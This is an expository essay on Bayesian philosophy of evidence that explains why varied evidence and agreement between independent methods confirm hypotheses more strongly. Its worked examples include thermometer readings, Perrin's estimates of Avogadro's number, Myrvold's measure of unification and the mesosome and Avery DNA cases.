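The strip shows that a definition of useful variety has to mention the hypothesis. In *Bayesianism and Diverse Evidence*, a reply to Wayne, Myrvold (1996) agreed that the correlation account was incomplete because it ignored how the hypothesis helps determine which diversity is relevant. He argued that the gap could be filled and that Wayne had found no serious flaw. In *A Bayesian account of the virtue of unification*, Myrvold (2003) showed that the support two bodies of evidence together give a hypothesis is the sum of the support each gives separately, plus a term for how far the hypothesis unifies them.

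Wayne's main complaint was that the account leaves the correlations themselves unexplained. Before James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, physicists were right to think of light and electricity as very different phenomena, but today they regard them as closely related. Theories evidently affect which facts people treat as similar, and Wayne thought a Bayesian should be able to explain how. In *When Do Scientists Prefer to Vary their experiments?*, a reply to Franklin and Howson, Collins (1984) had raised the related problem of what makes two experiments the same. If a grandparent repeats the reading with the parent's thermometer, that is a new test if the likely mistake lies in how people hold the thermometer, but not if it lies in the thermometer itself.

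### The eliminative account

In 1982, Paul Horwich argued that narrow evidence leaves many rival hypotheses plausible, whereas diverse evidence makes many of them improbable. As Wayne states Horwich's definition, one body of evidence is more diverse than another if it is significantly less probable under many of the rivals that had a substantial chance of being true, and more probable under few or none of them.

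The parent's rivals to a fever are the ways in which a child without one could produce the readings. The table below follows the same 1,000 children through a second test:

| What is the case | Children at the start | Left after two high ear readings | Left after one ear and one glass reading, both high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No fever, both thermometers sound | 729 | 9 | 9 |
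| No fever, only the ear thermometer faulty | 81 | 81 | 9 |
| No fever, only the glass thermometer faulty | 81 | 1 | 9 |
| No fever, both faulty | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Probability of a fever | 10% | 50% | 74% |

Almost the whole difference comes from the row in which only the ear thermometer is faulty. Repeating the ear reading cannot reduce the number of children in that row, so a faulty ear thermometer becomes the parent's main reason for doubt. A glass reading reduces the number from 81 to 9. Repeating the ear reading does better at ruling out the case in which only the glass thermometer is faulty, but that hardly matters, because a faulty glass thermometer cannot mislead a parent who never uses it. The possibility of a faulty thermometer also explains the correlations that the first account took for granted. A second ear reading is easy to predict from the first because a fault would make both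 wrong for the same reason.

Horwich's general argument runs as follows. The probability of the evidence is an average of its probabilities on all the hypotheses, weighted by how probable each hypothesis is:

P(E) = P(H1) × P(E | H1) + P(H2) × P(E | H2) + ... + P(Hk) × P(E | Hk)

H1 is the hypothesis under test, and Horwich assumed that it entails both the diverse and the narrow evidence, so the first term is the same for both. Many of the other terms are smaller for the diverse evidence, which lowers P(E) and so raises the probability of H1 by more.

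### Wayne's objections and Fitelson's replies

Wayne objected that Horwich had compared unlike hypotheses. H1 makes the evidence certain, while its rivals only make it more or less probable, and in science competing hypotheses are usually of the same type. If they all either entail the evidence or exclude it, Wayne thought the explanation was circular, because Horwich defined diverse evidence as evidence that excludes more rivals and then explained its value by saying that it excludes more rivals. This is a fair complaint about the algebra, but the parent still can't use the definition to identify the glass thermometer as the better test without knowing how thermometers go wrong.

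If all the hypotheses make the evidence only probable, Horwich's conclusion can fail. Wayne gave this example:

| Hypothesis | Probability beforehand | Probability of the diverse evidence | Probability of the narrow evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, under test | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| H2 | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| H3 | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The diverse evidence is less probable than the narrow evidence under both rival hypotheses, as Horwich's definition requires. But the probability of H1 is 11% after the diverse evidence and 21% after the narrow evidence.

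Fitelson (1997), in *Wayne, Horwich, and Evidential Diversity*, pointed out that Wayne's diverse evidence actually counts against H1, lowering its probability from 20% to 11%. Horwich never meant that varied evidence against a hypothesis should support it better than narrow evidence in its favour. Fitelson also showed that requiring both bodies of evidence to confirm H1 doesn't guarantee that the diverse evidence confirms it more. If we change the probability of the diverse evidence given H1 from 20% to 41%, that evidence raises the probability of H1 to 20.4%, but the narrow evidence still raises it slightly more, to 20.7%.

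Fitelson solved this by requiring that H1 make both bodies of evidence equally probable. The likelihood ratios then have the same numerator. Their denominators are weighted averages over the rivals, so if the diverse evidence is less probable on every rival, its denominator is smaller and its ratio larger. Fitelson proved that the result also holds if we measure support by the difference between the probabilities before and after the evidence, or by their ratio. The thermometers meet his requirement because every reading is certain if the child has a fever. Requiring the diverse evidence to be less probable on every rival is stricter than necessary, though, because the glass reading in the table did not meet that condition and still confirmed more.

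### Spread-out evidence can eliminate less

Fitelson still found Horwich's account unsatisfactory, mainly because evidence that looks varied need not be varied in Horwich's sense. In Horwich's own curve-fitting examples, data points spread along a straight line rule out more of the gently curving alternatives than bunched points do. But this advantage can disappear if the hypothesis under test is complicated and its rival is simple.

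Suppose the hypothesis is that a child's temperature rises every evening and falls every morning, and the only rival is that it stays at 39 degrees. Four readings spread over one day would show the temperature changing and so refute the rival. Four readings taken at eight in the evening over a month would cover a longer period, but they might all be 39, as both hypotheses predict, in which case they would eliminate neither.

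Horwich's account also assumes that simple hypotheses are more probable to begin with. Infinitely many complicated curves pass through any set of points, however widely spaced. Spreading the points out rules out more of the simple rivals, which helps only if simple hypotheses do start out more probable. Philosophers dispute this assumption, although Fitelson noted that many other Bayesian accounts of diversity also rely on it.

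Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, concluded that other sensible definitions of variety mostly could not rescue the eliminative approach, because for a large class of them he could construct cases in which less varied evidence confirms more. In one, a quantity lies between 0 and 3, and each of four hypotheses gives a probability distribution over its values. The narrow evidence places the quantity between 0 and 0.1, and the varied evidence, which covers a wider range, places it between about 0.86 and 1. The favoured hypothesis gives each piece of evidence a probability of about 6.6%. Its rivals give the varied evidence about 6% but the narrow evidence 1% or less. If the four hypotheses start out equally probable, the narrow evidence raises the favoured one from 25% to 76%, and the varied evidence raises it only to 27%.

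Covering a slightly wider range is a weak sort of variety, but the example shows that spreading evidence out doesn't replace checking what the rivals predict. By Horwich's definition, the evidence that Landes counts as narrow is the more diverse, because all three rivals make it less probable. This definition therefore gets the right answer here, but it uses "diverse" in a way that few people would recognise. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach has since applied the idea of elimination to rival explanations of a result.

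Wayne also mentioned the philosopher Clark Glymour's approach, which does not start from probabilities. Glymour held that varied evidence tests a hypothesis in more ways, which reduces the risk that it fits the evidence by accident. Wayne thought this had little to do with either rivals or correlations. But Glymour's point may be closer to the Bayesian accounts than Wayne allowed, because a hypothesis that fits by accident is a false one that fits anyway, and the likelihood ratio already takes account of how probable that is.

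### Confirmational independence

Fitelson thought the correlation account was right to look for some kind of independence but had picked the wrong kind. In his view, the support that the pieces of evidence give should be independent, rather than the pieces themselves. E1 and E2 are *confirmationally independent* regarding a hypothesis if each supports it to the same degree whether or not we already know the other. Fitelson developed this idea, partly from suggestions by Peirce, in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001).

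Taking support to be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (LR), we can always split the support from two pieces of evidence into two parts:

log LR(E1 and E2) = log LR(E1) + log LR(E2, given E1)

The last term is the logarithm of P(E2 | E1 and H) / P(E2 | E1 and not-H). If the evidence is conditionally independent, E1 makes no difference to either probability, so the term is log LR(E2) and the two supports add, as they did in the storm example.

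The first ear reading has a likelihood ratio of 5, because it is certain if the child has a fever and 20% probable if not. The second has a ratio of only 1.8 and the third of 1.1. The ratios never multiply to more than 10, however often the parent repeats the reading, because one thermometer in ten reads high for everyone. The glass reading has a ratio of 5 whether it comes first, second or tenth. One reading from each thermometer therefore multiplies the odds of a fever by 25, more than any number of readings from one of them could.

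Whether two pieces of evidence come out as independent depends on how we measure support. The following table gives the support from the glass reading on three measures:

| Measure of support | Glass reading alone | Glass reading after an ear reading |
|---|---|---|
| Difference: probability after minus probability before | 26 points | 38 points |
| Ratio: probability after divided by probability before | 3.6 | 2.1 |
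| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 5 |

The glass thermometer seems to become more informative after the ear reading on the difference measure, and less informative on the ratio measure. Neither result fits two instruments whose errors are unrelated. Both measures depend on the parent's probability before the glass reading, which the ear reading has changed.

The ratio measure also explains where the correlation account went wrong. If the hypothesis entails both pieces of evidence, they give independent support on that measure only if S is exactly 1, which is impossible for two thermometers this good. The measure therefore treats their shared success in detecting fevers as if it were redundancy. Fitelson argued that natural requirements on independent evidence rule out all but a very small class of measures, all based on likelihoods.

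The difference measure is still useful for other purposes. It measures how far belief moved, which is often what people want to know, but it doesn't show whether they have counted the same evidence twice. The choice of measure also doesn't affect which body of evidence confirms more. One reading from each thermometer makes a fever more probable than two readings from the same one, and confirms it more on all three measures.

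Confirmational independence doesn't require conditional independence. Suppose that the parent keeps both thermometers in one locked drawer and can't find the key on half of all evenings. Even if we know that the child has a fever, a high reading from one thermometer makes a high reading from the other more probable, because it shows that the drawer was open. But the key is lost equally often whether or not the child has a fever. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore still 25 (50% divided by 2%), and the second reading supports a fever as strongly as the first. A shared influence weakens the combined evidence when it raises the probability of agreement by a larger factor if the hypothesis is false than if it is true.

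Fitelson's account gives a condition for when support adds up, but it doesn't identify which sources meet it. To judge that, the parent still has to know what could make the thermometers go wrong. The example also assumes that everyone knows how often thermometers are faulty. In models where a source's reliability is in doubt, repeats can sometimes be more valuable than these figures suggest, because agreement may show that the source is reliable.

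### What "varied" means on each account

A hot bath can make a child without a fever read high on both thermometers. Suppose a fifth of children without a fever have just had a hot bath, and its effect wears off within an hour. After a high ear reading, the parent could use the glass thermometer immediately or wait an hour and use the ear thermometer again. If the second reading is also high, the probability of a fever is 32% with the glass thermometer and 46% with the ear thermometer. Repeating the ear reading later is the more varied test here because the bath can no longer affect it.

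On the correlation account, new kinds of evidence confirm more because a second result is varied to the degree that the first did not lead us to expect it. After the first high reading, a high glass reading was 73% probable and a high ear reading an hour later only 51%, so the later ear reading is the more varied evidence. On Horwich's account, evidence is varied only relative to a list of rival explanations. The glass thermometer tests whether the ear thermometer is faulty, and waiting tests whether the bath caused the high reading, so which counts as more varied depends on which rival is more probable. If nobody has thought of the bath, the glass thermometer will seem the better choice.

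For Fitelson, evidence is varied when each piece keeps its full strength once we know the others, and neither test meets that condition. The glass reading would have had a likelihood ratio of 2.8 by itself but has only 1.6 after the ear reading, because the bath could explain both readings. The later ear reading's ratio falls from 5 to 2.8, because a faulty thermometer could explain both ear readings. To get two fully independent readings, the parent would have to change the thermometer and wait.

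## Why is it so persuasive when different methods agree on one number?

The parent of the hot child only needed to know whether each thermometer read high. Scientists can often also compare the values that different methods give for the same quantity. The best-known case is that of the French physicist Jean Perrin, who in 1913 listed thirteen estimates of the number of molecules in a fixed amount of any substance. The estimates came from phenomena as different as the blue of the sky and the decay of radium, yet the largest was only a quarter bigger than the smallest. Many philosophers have taken this agreement as proof that molecules exist, but others think it shows something else.

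### Thirteen ways to count molecules

Nineteenth-century chemists could compare the weights of molecules but could not weigh one. They knew, for example, that an oxygen molecule weighs sixteen times as much as a hydrogen molecule. They therefore worked with gram-molecules, amounts of different substances that weigh in the same proportions as their molecules, such as 2 grams of hydrogen and 32 grams of oxygen. Every gram-molecule contains the same number of molecules, called Avogadro's number, N. If they knew N, they could divide 32 grams by it to find the weight of a single oxygen molecule.

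Perrin's best-known method used Brownian motion, the jiggling of microscopic grains in a liquid. Air gets thinner with altitude, and a gas of heavier molecules thins out faster. Perrin assumed that grains in a drop of water thin out with height in the same way, as if they were enormous molecules. Oxygen falls to half its density over about 5 kilometres. If the grains do so over 30 thousandths of a millimetre, each grain must weigh about 170 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. If the size and density of a grain show that it weighs 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams in the water, an oxygen molecule weighs about 4.7 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain about 68 × 10²² molecules.

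Another method used radium, which gives off alpha particles that turn into helium gas. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted the particles one at a time electrically. A gram of radium emits about 34 billion of them a second, or 1.072 × 10¹⁸ a year. James Dewar, and later Rutherford and Bertram Boltwood, collected the helium, which came to 39 cubic millimetres a year per gram of radium. A gram-molecule of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, about 574,000 times as much, so it must contain about 62 × 10²² atoms. This calculation does not depend on how grains behave in water.

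Perrin's table of 1913 included these methods and eleven others, sometimes combining several experiments into one figure:

| What the physicists studied | Estimates of N, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Resistance of gases to flowing (viscosity) | 62 |
| Brownian motion: spread of grains with height, their displacements, their rotations, their diffusion | 68.3, 68.8, 65, 69 |
| Light scattered by uneven density: cloudiness of fluids near the critical point, blue of the sky | 75, 60 (which Perrin marked as doubtful) |
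| Light given off by a hot black body | 64 |
| Electric charge on tiny spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Radioactivity: charge on the particles, helium produced, radium lost, energy given off | 62.5, 64, 71, 60 |

The modern value is 60.2, so eleven of the thirteen estimates were too high, and the average of all thirteen was about 10% too high. The four estimates from Brownian motion are closer to one another than to the modern value, which they exceed by 8% to 15%. All four calculations use the radius of the grains, so a mistake in measuring it could have affected them all.

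### A common cause, or a theory with all its quantities measured?

Perrin thought the agreement made the existence of molecules almost certain. The philosopher Wesley Salmon agreed, and Stegenga and Menon quote him as writing that it "would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms". Salmon's argument builds on Reichenbach's work on causation. If two things agree more closely than chance would allow, and neither affects the other, we should look for a common cause. Grains jiggling in a drop of water in one laboratory do not affect the particles that radium emits in another. But if matter consists of molecules, both experiments depend on how many there are, so we should expect their results to agree.

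The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, argues that this familiar story misdescribes what Perrin achieved. Throughout the nineteenth century, the theory that heat is the motion of molecules included quantities that nobody could measure, such as the mass and number of the molecules. According to van Fraassen, scientists expect to be able to measure all of a theory's important quantities, and to get the same value when they measure a quantity in different ways. He calls this *empirical grounding*. On his account, Perrin completed the grounding of the molecular theory and did not set out to prove that molecules exist. Perrin took it for granted that gases and liquids consist of particles. He also modelled molecules as hard, perfectly elastic balls, though research had already shown this model to be inadequate.

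Van Fraassen also stresses that the measurements depend on the theory. Newton's followers had faced a similar problem with mass. If two weights hang from a string over a pulley, their acceleration gives the ratio of their masses, but only if Newton's laws hold. Likewise, Perrin's calculation gives the number of molecules only if molecules exist and grains behave like large molecules. Perrin called this assumption plausible, not proven.

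Agreement between two calculated values can be informative even if the theory was needed to calculate them, because needing the theory doesn't guarantee that the values will match. To rule out empty agreement, van Fraassen adopts Clark Glymour's condition that the same measurements could have had an outcome that refuted the hypothesis. The gas law, for example, holds that pressure times volume divided by temperature is constant for a given amount of gas. A pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 30 give a constant of 0.2. These readings can't refute the law, because some constant will always fit them. A second set of 3, 1 and 15 also gives 0.2, but if the temperature had been 11, the result would have been 0.27 and the law would have failed.

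Perrin's results could have disagreed, as earlier results based on the molecular theory had. In the 1820s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas got inconsistent atomic weights from the densities of vapours, and in 1836 he said he would like to erase the word "atom" from science. Later the theory gave the wrong ratio between two measures of how much heat a gas absorbs, 1.67 where experiments showed 1.4. James Clerk Maxwell concluded in 1860 that this discrepancy overturned the whole hypothesis.

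So the agreement is still evidence, even though the calculations depend on theory. People who doubt that molecules exist can still put the observations into the formulas, and they will get nearly the same number each time. Perrin pointed out that we can even leave N out. If the radiation from a furnace and the spread of grains in water both give N, we can set the two formulas equal and use the furnace's light to predict how fast the grains spread. Without molecules, or something very like them, there is no obvious reason for such a prediction to succeed.

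Van Fraassen is more convincing about what the agreement can't settle. A theory on which matter merely behaves in every observable way as if it consisted of molecules would predict the same thirteen numbers, so the agreement gives no reason to prefer either theory to the other. It doesn't favour hard balls over other kinds of molecule either. It does favour theories that connect these phenomena through one number over theories that don't. Van Fraassen accepts that Perrin's results helped to end the search for an alternative to atomic theories of matter. He allows that one can also read them as evidence that molecules are real, although he finds that reading strange in retrospect.

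### How improbable is agreement by chance?

To calculate a likelihood ratio, we need to know how probable the agreement would be if the methods did not measure the same quantity. Suppose that each further method could then give any value from a hundredth of the first one to a hundred times as much, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The chance that a method lands between 0.8 and 1.25 times the first value is about 5%. If the methods do measure one quantity, and measure it fairly well, agreement this close is nearly certain. Each further method that agrees therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20, and three together have a ratio of 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. That would raise a hypothesis from odds of 1 to 100 to odds of 80 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

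Agreement on a yes-or-no question is usually much weaker evidence. Suppose a gardener suspects that a fertiliser makes tomato plants flower by June, but 60% of plants flower by then anyway. Three treated plants all flower by June. Even if the fertiliser always works, each plant gives a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, and the three together give about 4.6. Starting from the same odds of 1 to 100, the hypothesis would rise to a probability of only about 4%. The gardener would need eighteen flowering plants in a row to get a ratio above 8,000.

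Agreement on a number is informative because the results could have differed in so many ways. A yes-or-no trait can be just as informative if it is rare enough. If only 5% of untreated plants flowered by June, three flowering plants would also give a ratio of 8,000. Precise methods can provide even stronger evidence. On the assumptions above, a further method that agrees with the first to within 1% has a likelihood ratio of over 400, provided that the methods are accurate enough to agree that closely when they measure the same thing. If their usual errors are 10%, such close agreement is improbable on either hypothesis, and repeated agreement that close might mean that the experimenters had adjusted their results to match.

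In Perrin's table, all twelve other values lie between 0.8 and 1.25 times the first. If each agreement has a ratio of 20, the twelve ratios multiply to about 4 × 10¹⁵, but that treats the four values from Brownian motion as unrelated. Counting each of the six kinds of phenomenon once is safer, and leaves five agreements with the first and a ratio of 3.2 million. This still assumes that no single mistake could have produced the whole pattern. If there were a 1% chance of such a mistake, the ratio could not exceed 100, however many methods agreed.

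The evidence about power-seeking is more like the tomato plants than Perrin's table. Nobody has derived a quantity that should have the same value for organisms, firms, theorems and AI agents. They share a description, and how strongly that counts as evidence depends on how often the description would fit anyway.

### Consilience as repeated measurement

Malcolm Forster believes that, at least in physics, Whewell's consilience is agreement between measurements. Forster (2004) explains in *CONSILIENCE* that Newton used gravity to explain both the Moon's motion and an apple's fall. Both explanations contain the same adjustable quantity, the mass of the Earth, so each motion provides a separate measurement of it.

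With modern figures, the acceleration of a falling apple and the radius of the Earth give a mass for the Earth of 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms. The Moon's distance and orbital period give 6.03 × 10²⁴. These differ by about 1%, mainly because the second calculation ignores the Moon's mass. Newton couldn't express the result in kilograms, since nobody had yet measured the strength of gravity between objects of known mass, but he could check that the two motions required the same pull from the Earth.

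On Forster's reading, a theory must be specific enough for its quantities to be measured in more than one way. His example of a theory that fails is "everything is equal to everything else", which is highly unified but has no quantity for different measurements to agree on. This reading explains why some of Whewell's cases are so strong, but it covers fewer cases than Whewell's own definition, which did not require a number. Forster asks whether consilience occurs outside physics, and thinks that Darwin, at least, found connections between phenomena that nobody had expected to be related.

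Myrvold describes another pair of measurements from Newton, this time of an exponent. Suppose that the Sun's pull on the planets varies with some power of distance. For the inverse square law, that power is −2, and Kepler's third law gives exactly this value. Newton also showed that the power determines whether the long axis of a nearly circular orbit stays still or turns. If the axis moves forward by p degrees in each orbit, then:

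power = 1 ÷ (p/360 + 1)² − 3

When the axis stays still, p is 0 and the power is again −2. If the axis advanced 10 degrees per orbit, the power would be about −2.05. Astronomers could have known that the axes barely move even if they hadn't known Kepler's third law. But if a single force of this kind acts on all the planets, we can predict either fact from the other.

### Myrvold's measure of unification

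Myrvold defined unification as making facts informative about each other. He first measures how much information one fact provides about another:

I(E1, E2) = log₂ [P(E1 | E2) / P(E1)]

If learning E2 doubles the probability of E1, this comes to 1 bit. If E2 makes no difference, it is 0, and if E2 makes E1 less probable, it is negative. The formula gives the same answer with E1 and E2 exchanged. The degree to which a hypothesis H unifies the two facts is the information they would give about each other if H were true, minus the information they give anyway:

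U = I(E1, E2 | H) − I(E1, E2)

This quantity turns up in Bayes' rule. If we measure support by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities after and before the evidence, then:

support from E1 and E2 together = support from E1 + support from E2 + U

One of Myrvold's examples is Mars, which takes 1.88 years to go round the sky and appears to stop and move backwards for a while about every 2.14 years. On Copernicus's theory, Mars seems to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it, so the interval depends on how long the two planets take to go round the Sun. It must be 1.88 ÷ (1.88 − 1), or 2.14 years. In the simplest version of Ptolemy's theory, the Earth is at the centre and Mars moves on a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger one. The speeds on the two circles are unrelated, so the interval could have been almost anything.

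Suppose that both theories start at 50% and that each figure, taken alone, has a 1 in 16 chance of coming out as it did under either theory. On its own, neither figure supports either theory. But the chance of getting both is 1 in 16 under Copernicus's theory and 1 in 256 under Ptolemy's, so the pair raises the probability of Copernicus's theory from 50% to 94%. In the formula above, I(E1, E2 | H) is 4 bits and I(E1, E2) is about 3.1. U is the difference, about 0.9 bits, and it accounts for all the support.

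On the log-likelihood-ratio measure, the extra term is the information the facts give about each other if H is true, minus the information they give if H is false. Here that is 4 − 0 = 4 bits, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 16. This measure shows more clearly that a hypothesis gains from unifying the facts only to the extent that its rivals don't unify them equally well. Tycho Brahe's theory, in which the other planets go round the Sun and the Sun goes round the Earth, ties the two figures together just as Copernicus's does, so the figures don't favour either theory over the other.

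Ptolemy could make up the difference by adding a rule, and he did. His full theory made each planet's small circle keep step with the Sun, which also ties the interval to the period. But the circles could have moved in many other ways. If one in sixteen of the arrangements that his basic theory allows would fit as well, the theory with the rule starts out sixteen times less probable, which cancels the gain. Myrvold concludes that nobody needs to assume that nature is simple to prefer a unifying theory. Bayes' rule already accounts for unification, so adding a bonus for it would count it twice.

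Marc Lange, another philosopher of science, objected in 2004 that unification in Myrvold's sense is both too easy and too hard for a theory to achieve. The Mars example illustrates both problems. Myrvold had noticed that joining two facts with "and" doesn't unify them on his measure, but the bare statement that either both facts hold or neither does would score highly, even though it explains nothing. A complete theory, with every speed and distance filled in, scores no better than zero because it makes both facts certain, so learning one can't change the probability of the other.

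### One true value, or this value?

The complete theory's low score is consistent with the first rule for adding up evidence. Given that the value is, say, 62, the two measurements are independent, so their likelihood ratios multiply. Myrvold gives credit to a different hypothesis, that there is *one true value*, on which one measurement helps to predict the other.

If we know only that all the methods measure the same quantity, we can use the first result to predict the second. Once we know the quantity itself, we can predict both results from it, and the first adds nothing. Learning that the first result was a little high then gives us no reason to expect the second to be high too, unless the two methods share a source of error.

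The two hypotheses lead to the same total. Divide the possible values into twenty equally probable bands. Four perfect methods all give band 7, while on the rival hypothesis each method gives a band at random:

| | There is one true value | The true value is in band 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the first result | 1 | 20 |
| Likelihood ratio of each later result | 20 | 20 |
| Likelihood ratio of all four | 8,000 | 160,000 |
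| Starting odds, compared with "there is one true value" | 1 | 1/20 |
| Gain in the odds after allowing for this | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Four methods that agree on one number count as three agreements, because the first result only indicates the value, and the later ones test whether there is a single value. In the gas-law example, the first set of readings likewise fixed the constant and the second tested the law. The hypothesis that the quantity has one particular value appears to gain more from the four results than the hypothesis that it has some single value, but it starts out less probable by exactly the factor that the first result contributes.

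Myrvold treats his complete theories the same way. A finished version of Copernicus's theory inherits its advantage from the unfinished version, which has no figures filled in yet. Myrvold finds a similar stage in Whewell, who held that scientists choose a formula before they determine its coefficients. Different kinds of fact can then agree on a coefficient, which they could not do if the theory had fixed it from the start.

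### Why the pieces of evidence fit together

Evidence can also fit together without supporting the hypothesis. *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation*, by Wheeler and Scheines, uses a measure called focused correlation, which is Myrvold's U before taking the logarithm. A value above 1 means that the pieces of evidence fit together better when we assume the hypothesis than when we don't. Wheeler and Scheines proved that if each piece separately supports the hypothesis and the value is above 1, the pieces together support it more than one alone. The converse is false, because independent witnesses, the ideal sources in most discussions of evidence, always give a value below 1.

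Such witnesses, like the two friends who judged the weather separately, agree more often than they would by chance only because each tracks the fact. If each report has a correlation of 0.5 with the fact, the reports have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, and this correlation disappears once we assume the fact. U is then negative, although the second report still adds support.

Wheeler and Scheines conclude that one has to ask what makes the evidence fit together, and they use causal diagrams to answer. In their example, the police suspect Mrs White of murdering her employer, Dr Black, whose recent windfall gives her a motive. The police then learn of either a bankruptcy or an accusation. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the probability that White murdered Black is about 2% at the start and 9.5% once the police know of the windfall. The bankruptcy or the accusation alone would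 also have raised it to 9.5%.

| What the police learn next | How it is connected to the windfall | Probability that White is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper reports that Black is rich | The windfall caused the report | 9.5% |
| Miss Scarlett says that White did it | Through the murder, if White committed it | 33% |
| White has gone bankrupt | Not connected | 50% |

The newspaper report adds nothing, however closely it fits the windfall, because the police already know that Black is rich. Miss Scarlett's accusation does add support. Wheeler and Scheines proved that evidence in its position always adds more than evidence in the newspaper report's position, no matter how well the report fits. The bankruptcy doesn't fit the windfall, since neither makes the other more probable. It adds the most here because, on these numbers, White is far more likely to kill if she is poor *and* Black is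 rich. With other numbers, Miss Scarlett's accusation could add the most.

Schlosshauer and Wheeler (2011), in *Focused Correlation, Confirmation, and the Jigsaw Puzzle of Variable Evidence*, show that comparing how well evidence fits together can also mislead when the pieces differ in strength. Their example is a bookkeeper named Carson, whose employer suspects him of fraud. He is getting divorced, and he has either flown to Rio next to a dodgy financier or acquired an expensive lover. Suppose the probability of fraud starts at 1%, and that the divorce or the flight alone would raise it to 2%, and the lover alone to 10%. The divorce and the flight together raise it to 8%, and the divorce and the lover raise it to 12%. The first pair fits together better, with a focused correlation of 2 compared with 0.6, but the second pair is stronger evidence of fraud because the lover alone is already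 strong evidence. Schlosshauer and Wheeler worked out how far the strengths of the pieces can differ before this happens.

All thirteen estimates in Perrin's table depend on the number of molecules, but the four from Brownian motion also depend on the measured radius of the grains. Those four agree partly for a reason that has nothing to do with molecules, so they are weaker evidence than four estimates from unrelated phenomena would be.

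## What exactly must be independent of what?

Perrin's four estimates from Brownian motion show that using different experiments is not enough to make evidence independent. Stegenga and Menon find two ideas of independence in philosophers' writing on such cases, and argue that the more popular one guarantees less than people assume.

The popular view is that the methods must be independent. Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that biologists trust a structure they can see through several kinds of microscope because the instruments work by "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". Sylvia Culp wanted techniques that do not all rely on the same theory to interpret their raw data. Stegenga and Menon call this independence between methods ontic independence. A light microscope and an electron microscope have it whatever they are used to look at.

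Conditional probabilistic independence, by contrast, always concerns a particular hypothesis. Two pieces of evidence have it with respect to H if they meet four conditions:

1. P(H | E1) > P(H)
2. P(H | E2) > P(H)
3. P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H)
4. P(E1 and E2 | not-H) = P(E1 | not-H) × P(E2 | not-H)

Conditions 1 and 2 require each piece of evidence to confirm H by itself, and conditions 3 and 4 together amount to conditional independence. When all four hold, the two pieces confirm H more strongly together than either does alone, as the two friends' predictions did when each judged the weather separately.

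### Many tests of one preparation

In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists thought they had discovered a new structure inside *Bacillus* bacteria. P. Fitz-James called it the mesosome and suggested in 1960 that it was an organelle, a working part of the cell, in many kinds of bacteria. He had seen it with both light and electron microscopes and after preserving cells in different ways, and he claimed to have seen it in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists purified mesosomes from several species and ran numerous tests on them, and research into their function continued into the 1970s.

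Most scientists now think that mesosomes are artifacts created by the laboratory procedure. According to Stegenga and Menon, Fitz-James's different kinds of evidence shared a technique for preparing the samples. A fault in that technique would have shown up under every microscope. New ways of preserving the bacteria helped change biologists' minds. Robert Hudson thinks that a single method they considered more reliable influenced them more than agreement among many kinds of evidence.

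Nicolas Rasmussen also found that researchers treated agreement between methods as a sign that mesosomes were real, but blamed disagreement on differences in the experimental set-up. Agreement collected this way is weak evidence, because researchers would have had some agreement to report whether or not mesosomes existed.

But a shared weakness doesn't make the conclusion false. In the early twentieth century, biologists knew that if they injected mice with live, harmless pneumococci and dead pneumococci of a deadly type, the live ones became deadly too. Most people assumed that the substance responsible was a protein, because they thought DNA was too simple and repetitive to carry such complicated traits. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty used six kinds of evidence to argue that it was DNA.

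Critics replied that the samples were probably impure. Chemical tests of the time could miss up to 5% of protein, and a trace of protein might have been doing all the work. All six kinds of evidence came from samples that Avery's group had isolated and purified in the same way, so this one objection applied to all of them. But the objection did more damage to some results than to others:

| Result | Would we expect it if a trace of protein did the work? |
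|---|---|
| The sample had about the proportions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and phosphorus expected of DNA | Yes, because the sample was nearly all DNA |
| It absorbed ultraviolet light as DNA does | Yes |
| It moved in an electric field as DNA does | Yes |
| Its molecular weight was typical of DNA | Yes |
| Enzymes that break down protein and RNA had no effect on it | Only if the enzymes could not get at the protein |
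| An enzyme that breaks down DNA made it inactive | Only if the protein could not work without the DNA around it |

The first four results show what most of the sample consisted of, and the critics did not dispute this. The enzyme results were much harder for them to explain. The critics suggested that nucleic acid might have covered the protein and shielded it from the enzymes. Biologists later accepted that Avery's group was right, but the critics were still right that six tests of one preparation are not six independent tests.

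### Two clues that cancel out

Mesosomes and Avery's samples are cases where ontic independence failed. Stegenga and Menon also show that evidence can be ontically independent and still not add up. In their example, a detective is investigating a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla, in California. A blond hair on the body must be the murderer's, and so must some type A blood. The laboratory equipment for analysing hair has nothing important in common with the equipment for analysing blood. If there are 100 suspects, all equally likely to be guilty, their figures work out like this:

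| Suspects who match | From La Jolla | From elsewhere | Probability that the murderer is from La Jolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clues yet | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Blond hair | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Type A blood | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Blond hair and type A blood | 10 | 20 | 33% |

Each clue alone raises the probability that the culprit is from La Jolla, but the two together lower it. Most blond suspects from La Jolla do not have type A blood, while all blond suspects from elsewhere do. If hair colour and blood type had been independent within each group, 18 suspects from La Jolla and 8 from elsewhere would have matched both clues, and the probability would have risen to 69%.

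Stegenga and Menon suggest that a local gang might choose its members by hair colour and blood type. A detective who only checked that the two laboratories worked separately would not discover this, because the connection is between the facts, not between the methods of finding them. In another example, a nurse reports that a patient is receiving one drug and a machine shows that the patient is also receiving a second. Each drug alone improves the patient's chances, but together they form a deadly toxin.

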